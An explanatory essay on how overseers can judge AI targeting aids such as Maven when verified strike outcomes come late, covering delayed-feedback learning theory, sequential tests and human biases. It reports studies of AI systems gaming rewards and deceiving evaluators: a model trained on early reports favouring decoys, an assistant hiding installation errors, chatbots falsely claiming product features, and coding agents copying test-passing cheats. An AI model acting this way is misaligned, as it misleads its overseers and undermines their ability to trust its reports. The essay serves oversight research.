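One of several partial solutions is "contraction", proposed by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The most lenient judge releases the most people and so reveals the most outcomes. A model then picks which of those people to detain until it is as strict as another judge, and the researchers compare how many of the defendants released by each fail to return. A military version could use strikes approved by the officer who rejects the fewest suggestions. The comparison would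 be fair only if officers saw similar targets, and officers in different sectors often don't. It also couldn't cover targets that the aid dismissed before any officer saw them.

A newer result, which D'Amour (2025) explains with bank loans in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, allows a direct comparison between people who use an aid and people who don't. A bank that gives an AI tool to randomly chosen loan officers can measure whether the tool improves their decisions, even though it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. It can't do the same for the AI acting alone. If the AI would have lent to people the officers turned down, the bank can only calculate a best and a worst case, and the gap between them grows with the number of such people.

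The trial assumes that one decision does not affect the outcome of another. This assumption is plausible for loans, but a strike on one launcher may lead the enemy to move all the others. *Hidden Tails* (2026) applies the same best-case and worst-case approach to rare, very bad outcomes. It also shows how to rank the missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to the resources needed to obtain it, which is relevant to an overseer who has one spare drone and must choose which strike to check.

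### How delay affects an aid that learns

Delay also matters when an aid retrains on its own results, or when an overseer repeatedly chooses between two aids based on their records. Theorists measure the loss in performance as regret, which is how much worse the learner did than if it had made the best single choice every time.

In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay adds a fixed amount to the regret if each outcome is random and independent of the others, but multiplies the regret if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

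Suppose, for example, that a learner chooses between two options, one 10 percentage points better than the other, and that its regret without delay is at most the square root of the number of decisions. Now suppose 99 results are always outstanding.

| Upper limit on regret | After 10,000 decisions | After 40,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100 | 200 |
| Delay, random outcomes | about 110 | about 210 |
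| Delay, outcomes chosen by an adversary | 1,000 | 2,000 |

With random outcomes, all results from the same option are equally informative. The learner can use old results as they come in, and it loses only by choosing the worse option while it waits, at most about 10 in total. Against an adversary, the order matters, because a result from last week may describe a situation that the adversary has since changed. For this case, Joulani and colleagues used a method that runs 100 separate copies of the learner, each of which waits for its own result before deciding again. Each copy learns from only a hundredth of the decisions, so the copies repeat one another's mistakes.

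These figures are worst-case guarantees and don't predict what a real aid would lose. Joulani and colleagues also had no proof that multiplication was unavoidable for a learner that sees only the results of its own choices, as a decision aid does. Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, studied such learners with delays that an adversary controls. They proved that when the learner chooses from a limited set of strategies, the best possible guarantee adds a separate penalty for delay, which grows with the square root of the total delay. With a constant delay, a campaign four times as long has twice the penalty. This is milder than multiplication, but the penalty keeps growing, whereas with random outcomes it levels off.

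War falls somewhere between the two cases. An enemy that moves its launchers and improves its decoys is an adversary, but unlike the adversary in the worst-case mathematics, it doesn't know everything about the aid and can't control every outcome.

The most recent advance concerns delays that depend on the result, as they often do in strike reporting. A burning vehicle appears on video at once, while a missed launcher may surface only when it fires. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, studied learners that generalise from one option to another through shared features, much as an aid applies what it learned from one vehicle to similar ones. A delay unrelated to the result only adds a fixed penalty, as in the simpler problem, but when the delay depends on the result, the penalty grows with the square root of the number of features,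 so 100 features make it ten times as large. Real image models are far more complicated than the simple linear models the proof covers, so the tenfold figure isn't an estimate for any military system.

*Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) considers a learner that sees an immediate signal, such as footage of an explosion, and gets the true result later. The signal reduces the learner's regret if it has a stable statistical link to the result and there are fewer kinds of signal than decisions made during the delay. If an adversary controls the link, the signal does not improve the best achievable regret rate. An enemy can gain some of that control by using decoys that burn convincingly.

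### Assumptions that fail in war

Wald's test assumes that outcomes are independent. Strike outcomes rarely are, because many depend on the same database record, the same night's weather or the same decoy design. Suppose verified outcomes come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group. The standard correction makes each outcome worth about a quarter of an independent one, so the overseer needs about 220 outcomes instead of 60, and detection takes 41 days instead of 33. Correlated outcomes also cause false alarms. If one stale record sends five strikes to the same empty depot, the score reaches 32 and the overseer withdraws a sound aid over a single mistake.

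The test also assumes a constant fault rate. It usually clears any aid that is right more than about 85.5% of the time, including one that is faulty only one week in four and right 87.5% of the time on average. A common remedy is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which never lets the score fall below its starting point, so months of good results can't offset a new fault. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents related tests that an overseer can check continuously without raising the false alarm rate, and that work when results arrive late or in batches.

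None of these methods helps if the aid changes faster than its results arrive, as with the replacement of Claude in Maven. The overseer can still combine results across versions, but only by assuming that the updates did not affect the fault.

Finally, the overseer has to know how often a sound aid would be right, and the 90% in the example depends on the battlefield as well as the software. An enemy that uses enough decoys can lower a sound aid's true score from 90% to 80%. Wald's test would then lead the overseer to withdraw the aid, even though every outcome used in the test had been verified correctly.

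## Checking what early feedback has taught the aid

Late results can create a fault as well as make one harder to find. Anyone who trains or tunes an aid before the true results arrive has to use earlier evidence, such as first reports from the strikes, so the aid learns to recommend strikes that produce good first reports. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes the same problem in chatbots. Ratings collected during a conversation train a model to win immediate approval, but that approval can be misleading if the consequences of the model's advice appear later.

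### How an aid learns to choose decoys

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 sites look like missile launchers, of which 120 are real and 80 are decoys. An aid picks 100 of them for aircraft to strike. As in the earlier decoy example, first reports list 90% of the struck decoys and 60% of the struck real launchers as destroyed. Every real launcher reported destroyed was in fact destroyed.

| How the aid picks 100 sites | Real launchers struck | Decoys struck | Reported kills | Launchers really destroyed |
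|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 | 40 | 72 | 36 |
| To destroy as many launchers as possible | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| To get as many reported kills as possible | 20 | 80 | 84 | 12 |

The aid in the last row destroys a fifth as many launchers as the honest one, but its record looks 40% better.

An aid can learn to favor decoys without being programmed to look for them. It only needs some visible difference that goes with good reports, such as decoys standing in the open while crews hide the real launchers. If the aid starts by picking at random, its first 100 strikes hit about 40 decoys and 60 launchers, and in samples that size a gap between 90% and 60% good reports will nearly always be distinguishable from chance. One round of training could therefore teach the aid to put exposed sites first. With the 30-day delay from the previous section, that could happen before the first verified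 outcome arrives.

Training also exaggerates the bias in the reports. A strike on a decoy is only one and a half times as likely as a strike on a launcher to be reported as a kill, yet training doubles the decoys' share of strikes, from 40% to 80%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar process that leads chatbots to agree with their users. People comparing answers favour agreeable ones, so the reward that developers derive from those comparisons does too, and training on that reward strengthens the bias.

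A better image model would make this aid destroy fewer launchers. An aid that can't tell decoys from launchers destroys 36 launchers, while one that can tell them apart perfectly and selects targets to maximize reported kills destroys 12.

Adding a few verified outcomes to the training data barely helps. If the trainers verify 2% of strikes and replace the first reports of those strikes with the verified outcomes, the decoys' apparent success rate falls from 90% to about 88%, still far above the launchers' 60%. It drops below 60% only when the trainers verify more than a third of the strikes on decoys. They would do better to use the same few outcomes to estimate how often a reported kill is real at each kind of site, and then discount all the reports accordingly.

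### When the judge sees only part of the result

Most research on this problem concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which output they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when people see only part of what they are comparing. In one example, an assistant installs software for a user who later reads the log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If an installation fails and the log has no record of it, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid the failure or never attempted the installation. Unless the user is suspicious enough, training rewards the assistant for hiding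 errors.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained system with the best possible one. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the trained system's results by more than the best system's. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the trained system's results by less, but the results are worse because the system has given up real performance to make a good impression. They proved that if a given event always looks the same to the evaluator, a system that looks as good as possible to the evaluator but doesn't perform as well as possible must show at least one of these failures.

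The invented example of Sites A and B shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification. Assume that the evaluator believes every first report, that all reported kills at tunnel mouths like Site A are real, and that reports include every launcher destroyed in the open, as at Site B. In 100 strikes on tunnel mouths, a sound aid destroys 40 launchers and the evaluator counts 30, 10 too few. In 100 strikes in the open, the misaligned aid destroys 18 and the evaluator counts 90, 72 too many. Moving from A to B is deceptive inflation because the overestimate grows from 0 to 72 and the record looks better. It is also overjustification because the underestimate shrinks from 10 to 0 while the aid destroys fewer launchers.

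Overjustification doesn't require false reports. An aid might learn to keep a drone over every target to film the wreck when the drone could be finding another launcher. Overseers want some filming, so it is hard to decide how much is too much.

Trainers who know what evaluators will believe when they see a given record can partly correct for those beliefs. In four small simulations, standard training never found the best behaviour, while training with this correction found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those to luck. The correction can't supply information that the evaluators never had. If a burning decoy and a burning launcher look identical on video, no number of ratings of the video will teach an aid which one to hit.

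A later theoretical paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), proposes giving the reward model only the information the evaluator had in such cases. Otherwise the model may learn to reward things the evaluator did not know about. For example, if officers rate strikes from video while the reward model also receives radar data, it could learn to give a decoy's radar signature a high score.

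In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which models seemed to learn to mislead real people. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked 45 people to judge the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The programming reward was a kind of early report, because a program earned it by passing the two easiest tests.

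In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. During training, the program cut the stories so short that in more than 85% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never received the stories. Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems for one of the two reward models and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the misleading pattern disappeared. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't get worse as the reward rose. The cuts alone may therefore not explain the original result.

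This criticism greatly weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary chatbot training. It matters less for a decision aid trained on first reports, because those reports really do lack the information. A reward model that scores answers about a story it has never seen is much like an officer who scores a strike from a flash on a video. Once the model and its judge could both read the story, the model learned to answer correctly.

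### Waiting for the result, or simulating it

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference it makes to ask for ratings later. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the product specifications. A larger language model played the shoppers during training. One chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after the simulated shopper had found out whether the purchase met the requirement, a method called hindsight simulation.

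Two hundred people then tried one chatbot or the other. The value of each outcome was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
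| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An overseer who saw only the first row would think the two chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained with hindsight, people who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to make better purchases. For the one trained on immediate ratings, the researchers found no such link. So a proxy signal that works for one aid may not work for another that was trained on it. For example, footage of explosions might be useless for judging an aid trained on such footage, even if it is a fair guide to other aids.

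A follow-up study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared the chatbot's answers before and after training on immediate satisfaction. When a product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, the share of answers claiming that it had the feature rose from 12% to 68%. When the specification was missing, the share rose from 21% to 85%. The model's internal probabilities suggested that training had not made it much worse at identifying the truth, but that it had mostly stopped reporting it. A decision aid with this fault could pass a test of recognising launchers and still recommend the wrong sites.

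These were small models in an artificial shop, and the simulation had the correct specifications. A military simulation would need data on which sites hold decoys, and if those data existed, the aid wouldn't need to learn this from strikes. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. That argument is weaker for an aid that chooses targets, because if the simulation counts decoys as launchers, the aid can still earn simulated kills by choosing decoys.

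### Retraining every night

An aid in daily use might learn from each day's results, and errors could build up. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with small language models that shopped in a simulated store by day. Each night the models retrained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successes. They started at about 13 points out of 100. When the judge knew the true outcomes, the models reached about 62 within a week and stayed there.

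In another version, the judge was a separate program that read the users' reactions. Some users politely thanked the model after it had failed, and the judge counted those failures as successes. Three of the five models learned from one, two or three such failures on the first night. Their scores had fallen to 3 points or less by the next day and never recovered.

A stricter judge ignored any reaction that was not a clear verdict. It kept four of five models close to the true-outcome models for two weeks, but clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22 points. Models that never retrained stayed at about 14 for the two weeks Kongsilp followed them. If an aid already works well when it enters service, not retraining it may be safer than retraining it on the few reliable results that come in.

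Kongsilp also tried a customer-service task in which customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking. The judge read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it. An officer who praises a recommendation after watching an explosion may likewise be sincere but know little about the result.

These models were tiny compared with those in Maven, and the ones that collapsed in the store had mostly stopped completing purchases. That is a loss of skill, not a hidden goal, and an overseer would notice it quickly. The speed of the collapse is more relevant, because a few false successes ruined a model overnight, whereas correcting a strike report can take months.

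### Bad examples in a shared record

An aid can also pick up bad habits without retraining if it reads a record of earlier work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents to report a task they couldn't complete and forbade them to write code just to pass the tests. Only 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. Others could read a record of their teammates' programs, which automatically labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of these agents, 94% cheated when the record contained a cheating program labelled "accepted", compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

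Correcting the record afterwards helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them cheated anyway. After a teammate's warning, 20% still cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, and 82% if the record already showed it as accepted. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that Google DeepMind saw something similar among 100 agents working on 71 mathematics problems, where an exploit spread within 27 minutes and was used to falsely "solve" the last 34.

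The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The habit also weakened when a new agent took over. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent started with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

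A strike database that lists decoys as destroyed launchers contains failures that were accepted as successes, and a language model that consults it could copy them. Vaid's percentages don't apply to strikes, because Vaid studied only programming, where the agents were breaking an explicit rule. An aid breaks no rule by recommending another site that resembles a recorded success, so it might copy a bad example even more readily. Vaid suggests withholding the "accepted" label until the work has passed hidden tests. For strikes, that would mean marking each result "unverified" in the database until someone has checked it. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting a bad example works better than marking it as rejected.

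### Whether military aids learn from strike reports

It is not public whether anyone retrains Maven's models on damage reports. CSIS does not report that damage assessments or analyst-reviewed image labels go back into training.

The best evidence that a military decision aid learns from results is The Decoder's report that Maven considers past performance when recommending weapons. No public source establishes whether that performance is judged from first reports or verified outcomes, so the rankings may already favour weapons that produce impressive footage.

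Another, weaker route requires no machine learning. Staff try several tools or settings and keep the ones that seem to work. Maven makes this easy because, according to CSIS, it includes a tool that lets users build, test and release their own functions without writing code. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which uses Maven to prepare exercises, says its developers can show users a working tool "within days" and refine it with their feedback. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group, describes Maven itself as the product of repeated feedback from field exercises.

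This way of working is fine in exercises, where someone can check what was really at each site. It becomes a problem if staff continue it in a war, when they can rely only on first reports. Suppose they try three settings of an aid on 100 strikes each.

| Setting | Decoys among the 100 sites | Reported kills, on average | Launchers really destroyed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 66 | 48 |
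| Medium | 40 | 72 | 36 |
| Bold | 60 | 78 | 24 |

Over 100 strikes, the bold setting would get more reported kills than the cautious one about 98% of the time. Staff who kept the bold setting would halve the number of launchers destroyed while trying to improve the aid. If they repeated the exercise each month, the aid could end up much like one trained on reported kills. An overseer who asked only about training would hear, truthfully, that there had been none.

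### Comparing the aid with an untuned copy

The overseer should ask which results people used to train the aid or choose its settings, and whether they counted unverified strikes as successes. The overseer can also keep a copy of the aid from before anyone tuned it on early reports, and run both versions on the same sites. In the 200-site example, if the original picked at random, the tuned aid would have replaced 40 hidden sites with 40 exposed ones. The overseer could see that shift immediately, without knowing which sites were decoys.

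The shift may be justified, because the enemy may have moved real launchers into the open, or the aid may have learned correctly that exposed launchers are easier to destroy. Even so, scarce verification should go to the exposed sites. If the first reports are right, 90% of strikes there destroyed a launcher, whereas none did if the sites are all decoys. Each verified failure there therefore multiplies the score in Wald's test by ten, and two in a row would take it past the threshold of 19. The previous section's example needed about 60 outcomes from strikes in general. The two sites checked should be far enough apart that one bad record or one group of decoys couldn't account for both failures.

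## Tracing a bad result to the right cause

Two failed strikes on exposed sites can show that an aid has gone wrong, but not what to change. Many decisions by people and programs lead to a strike, which produces a single result. Working out which decisions deserve the blame or praise for that result is the credit assignment problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a study of AI systems with several learning agents, illustrates it with chess. A program that receives only the win or loss doesn't have enough information to identify which moves decided the game, and the last move alone doesn't explain the result.

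### Several repairs for one failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image model wrongly labels 100 vehicles as launchers. Analysts catch 80 of these errors and officers catch half of the other 20, so aircraft strike 10 wrong vehicles. Halving the model's errors would cut the wrong strikes to 5. The wrong strikes would also fall to 5 if analysts caught 90 of the 100 errors, or if officers caught three-quarters of the errors that reached them.

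The model made the original mistake, but the analysts and officers could each have stopped it. Retraining the officers may be the quickest fix, but if the aid is misaligned, this would leave the fault in place and make safety depend on whoever is on duty.

Researchers who study failures in teams of AI programs usually look for the original mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Finding that step is hard even with a full transcript because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, a bad early decision may have no visible effect until many steps later.

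*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) measured how often AI models could find the faulty step. In one system, Magentic-One, they found 8% of early errors, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of late ones. Most of that system's failures began early. Timing made little difference in the other two systems, but strikes may well resemble Magentic-One, because video can show a bomb missing but not a wrong database entry from last month.

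### A naval game with two AI advisers

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied how people correct themselves after a bad result. Each player had five aircraft to defend one carrier and attack another. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser suggested how many aircraft to send to defend and another how many to send to attack. The player then had 30 seconds to decide. At the end, the player saw a final score based on the damage to the two carriers.

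Thirty people took part. The researchers left out three who had played six identical games and one who had used the interface incorrectly. The other 26 each played six games after two practice games.

Players scored best when they launched their defensive aircraft late and a few at a time. The defence adviser favoured launching several at once, as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less, but players who attacked early in a bad game often attacked later in the next one.

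| What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the effect of a bad game on switching depend on the player's overall strategy? | Yes: χ²(3) = 11.85, p = 0.008 |
| Did it depend on attack timing, among players who kept the same defence? | Yes: χ²(1) = 9.18, p = 0.002 |
| Did it still do so after adding players who made moderate changes to their defence? | Yes: χ²(1) = 8.01, p = 0.005 |
| Did players become more cautious after big losses than after big wins? | Yes: U = 547, p = 0.043 |
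| Did they do so when small losses and wins counted too? | No clear difference: U = 1,582, p = 0.135 |

Here p is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players corrected the wrong part of their plan, possibly because holding aircraft back feels natural after a loss.

The tests support a narrower claim. None of them directly compares how often players changed their attack with how often they changed their defence, and the test with the lowest p-value includes only players who kept the same defence. Players who had launched their defence early and all at once often switched strategy after a bad game (p = 0.011). Parakh and Feigh object that these players tended not to move far enough towards the defence that worked best.

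The order of the games is another problem. Difficulty changed with every game, and a hard game always came before an easier one. The advisers were also poorly trained in the easy games, so some players may have been responding to the new game rather than to the last result.

The experiment also does not show that delay caused the errors. It had no comparison group that received immediate feedback on each decision, and all players could see a running score. The 26 players, all gamers aged 18 to 39, supplied at most 130 pairs of consecutive games. The "best" defence was only the one that had scored highest in these games. Parakh and Feigh collected ratings of trust in each adviser but did not analyse them, so it is unclear whether players who changed the attack blamed the attack adviser.

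The mistake they describe would be easy to make with a system like Maven. If strikes on launchers kept failing, staff might change the weapon recommendations even though the labels were at fault.

### Correcting again before the first correction shows

Older research found a related error in people who manage inventory. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, described a game about a beer supply chain. Four players ran a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and beer arrived several simulated weeks after they ordered it. A case in stock cost 50 cents a week, and an unfilled order cost a dollar.

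Customer demand rose once, from four cases a week to eight, and stayed there, but factory orders climbed to an average peak of 32. Teams' costs averaged ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

Sterman fitted such a rule to each player's orders and found that players took account of only about a third of the beer already on its way. When stocks looked low they ordered again, and then everything arrived. When asked afterwards to draw customer demand, most players drew a large rise and fall, blaming customers for a swing that their own orders had created.

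The results come from 44 players in 11 of 48 games, because Sterman discarded games with serious bookkeeping errors. This probably skewed the sample slightly towards better players. Like the naval game, the experiment had no version without delays, but the fitted rule does show a specific mistake.

An overseer could make the same mistake when correcting an aid. Suppose results take 30 days, and on day 30 the overseer sees too many wrong targets and tightens the aid's settings. The results that arrive on days 37, 44, 51 and 58 all come from strikes made before that change. An overseer who tightened the settings each time would have made five corrections by day 60, when the first one's effects would start to show. If the first correction was the right size and the others matched it, the aid would have five times the correction it needed. A list of recent changes, with the date when results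 from each are due, would help prevent this.

### When experience makes judgement reliable

Commanders can trust an experienced officer's sense of which part of the system is at fault only under certain conditions. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, agreed on two. The work must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition deserves trust.

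War can meet the condition about cues. Kahneman and Klein list it, with poker, as an uncertain activity that still rewards skill. Late and false strike reports undermine the condition about feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. An officer who takes a burning decoy as proof that his hunch about a launcher was right gets equally misleading feedback.

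Skill in one task also doesn't guarantee skill in another. An analyst who learns within a minute whether each bomb hit its aim point could become excellent at judging aim while learning nothing about whether the targets were real. Kahneman and Klein reviewed earlier research rather than running an experiment, and they give no figure for how quick feedback has to be.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

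Once a result arrives, it can distort how people judge the decision. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of its result, even when the result provides no new information about the decision's quality.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on whether a decision's result changes how people rate the decision. In one, 20 students rated a doctor's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both cases. When the researchers asked eight of the students whether results should count, seven said no, but those seven had shown the bias too.

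In another experiment, researchers asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose between two decks of cards for them. A red card won money. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, then switched to the half-red one. Of the 29 students told that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose. Of the 29 told that the classmate had lost both times, only 3 became more willing, and 12 became less willing. Yet switching made more sense after losing the first draw, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to avoid that deck.

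Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. Ratings of the decision after good and bad results differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large gap. The gap was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said results shouldn't count.

In the launcher example, someone who judged each recommendation by its result would call the sound aid wrong in 60 strikes out of 100 and praise the misaligned aid for its occasional hits.

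Baron and Hershey accept results as fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew, or when a series of results reveals the true odds. Wald's test uses results in the second way. Outcome bias is a reason not to redesign an aid because of one burnt lorry, but it doesn't justify ignoring a long run of verified failures.

### Whether future officers follow wrong advice

An officer who approves a bad recommendation may also need correcting. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how readily future officers accept wrong advice. At West Point, the US Army's academy, 236 cadets each sorted ten pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy in May 2025, with 7 or 10 seconds per picture. In most cases the cadet then saw a second opinion, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers chose at random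 whether the advice was right and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. The main results cover AI advice on the five easier pictures.

| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Cases analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
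| Did not switch when the AI's advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all cases, including those where the advice was right. The last row, which comes from a separate statistical model, is therefore a better guide to how people respond to wrong advice. The difference between 3.9% and 9.0% is very unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 13.54, p < 0.001).

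The third row seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Five easy pictures for each of 236 cadets, with AI advice on about 44% of them, would give about 519 cases, almost exactly the number analysed. Kahn and colleagues may therefore go too far in reading the row as a sign that both groups often distrust good advice.

The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the study can't establish that. Their practice scores were also higher (77% correct against 52%), and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but not for every difference between the groups.

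Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the source was described as "extensively tested" and in 4.6% when it was described as "still in testing". Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets had been told. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to the source's accuracy. A reassuring description of a real aid could likewise increase reliance on it, even if no verified outcomes supported that description.

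The cadets got no results after the ten test pictures, so the study measures how people take advice, not how they learn from late results.

### Using records made before the result

Outcome bias can distort the reasons people reconstruct after a strike, so the overseer needs a record made at the time of the recommendation. In the launcher example, the overseer could use such a record to distinguish three faults that all lead to a strike on Site B.

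| Fault | Recorded chance of a launcher at Site B | Age of the evidence | Recommendation when rerun with the correct 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale record | 60% | Last month | Site A |
| Weak image model | 60% | This morning | Site A |
| Wrong goal | 20% | This morning | Site B |

For the last column, someone enters the correct figure by hand and runs the aid again. The misaligned aid still recommends Site B because a wrong estimate did not cause its recommendation. This check requires the estimates the aid actually used, and an explanation a language model writes afterwards may not contain them.

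None of the studies above tested whether such records help an overseer of a military aid, but *Seeing the Whole Elephant* hints that they might. In one system, AI models identified the faulty program 53% of the time when that program processed data and 22% of the time when it searched the web. Processing data tends to leave clear traces of errors, but the two kinds of program also make different errors, so the traces may not explain the whole gap.

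The overseer should then judge the recommendation by what was known when it was made. Given its own figures, the misaligned aid was wrong to choose Site B even when the strike happened to destroy a launcher. Reviewing only failures would miss such cases. Baron and Hershey remark that people rarely set up inquiries into policies that turned out well, so the overseer should review some successful strikes too.

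Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing bad outcomes from the decision maker's point of view, but they didn't test whether this helps. *Trust the process not the product* (Colorado Division of Probation Services, 2019) gives supervisors similar advice. Some evidence from auditing suggests that simple instructions can reduce the bias, though Aiyer and colleagues found that believing results shouldn't count is not enough to prevent it. A safer method is to hide the result from the reviewer until the review is finished.

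Before changing the aid, the overseer should also list several possible explanations and the pattern of errors each would produce. If the cause is stale records, wrong recommendations should cluster around old entries. If the image model is weak, errors should be most common in particular terrain or weather. If the aid is misaligned, they should occur mostly where reported kills differ from real ones. More than one explanation may be right, as the disputed accounts of the Minab strike suggest.

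A team can produce such a list early with Klein's "premortem", in which it imagines that its plan has already failed and spends two minutes writing down reasons. Kahneman and Klein recommend the exercise to counter overconfidence, and cite research in which people thought of more criticisms when told that an outcome was certain. Whether a longer list leads overseers to the right repair remains untested. Parakh and Feigh's proposed display, which highlights how much each decision contributed to the result, is also untested.

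## Judging the aid early by evidence from the battlefield

Nobody can trace a bad result to its cause until the result arrives, so in the meantime the overseer has to judge the aid by proxy signals. Some of those signals cannot stand in for the outcome. Medical researchers have a strict test for whether a proxy can replace an outcome, because they often have to judge a drug before they know which patients it will save.

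### Prentice's test and the heart drugs that failed it

A drug trial that waits for deaths can take many years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as the size of a tumour. They call this a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined when a surrogate is good enough. *Informed decision‐making*, a survey of methods for evaluating surrogates, gives his main criterion, which is that the surrogate should capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once you know the surrogate, learning which treatment a patient had should tell you nothing more:

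chance of the outcome, given the proxy and the treatment = chance of the outcome, given the proxy alone

The surrogate must also predict the outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists two further conditions: the treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome.

A proxy can predict the outcome well and still fail the main criterion, as doctors learned from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. There was a convincing reason for the link: as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress extra beats, although, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline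 on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, nobody had verified that the drugs reduced sudden deaths.

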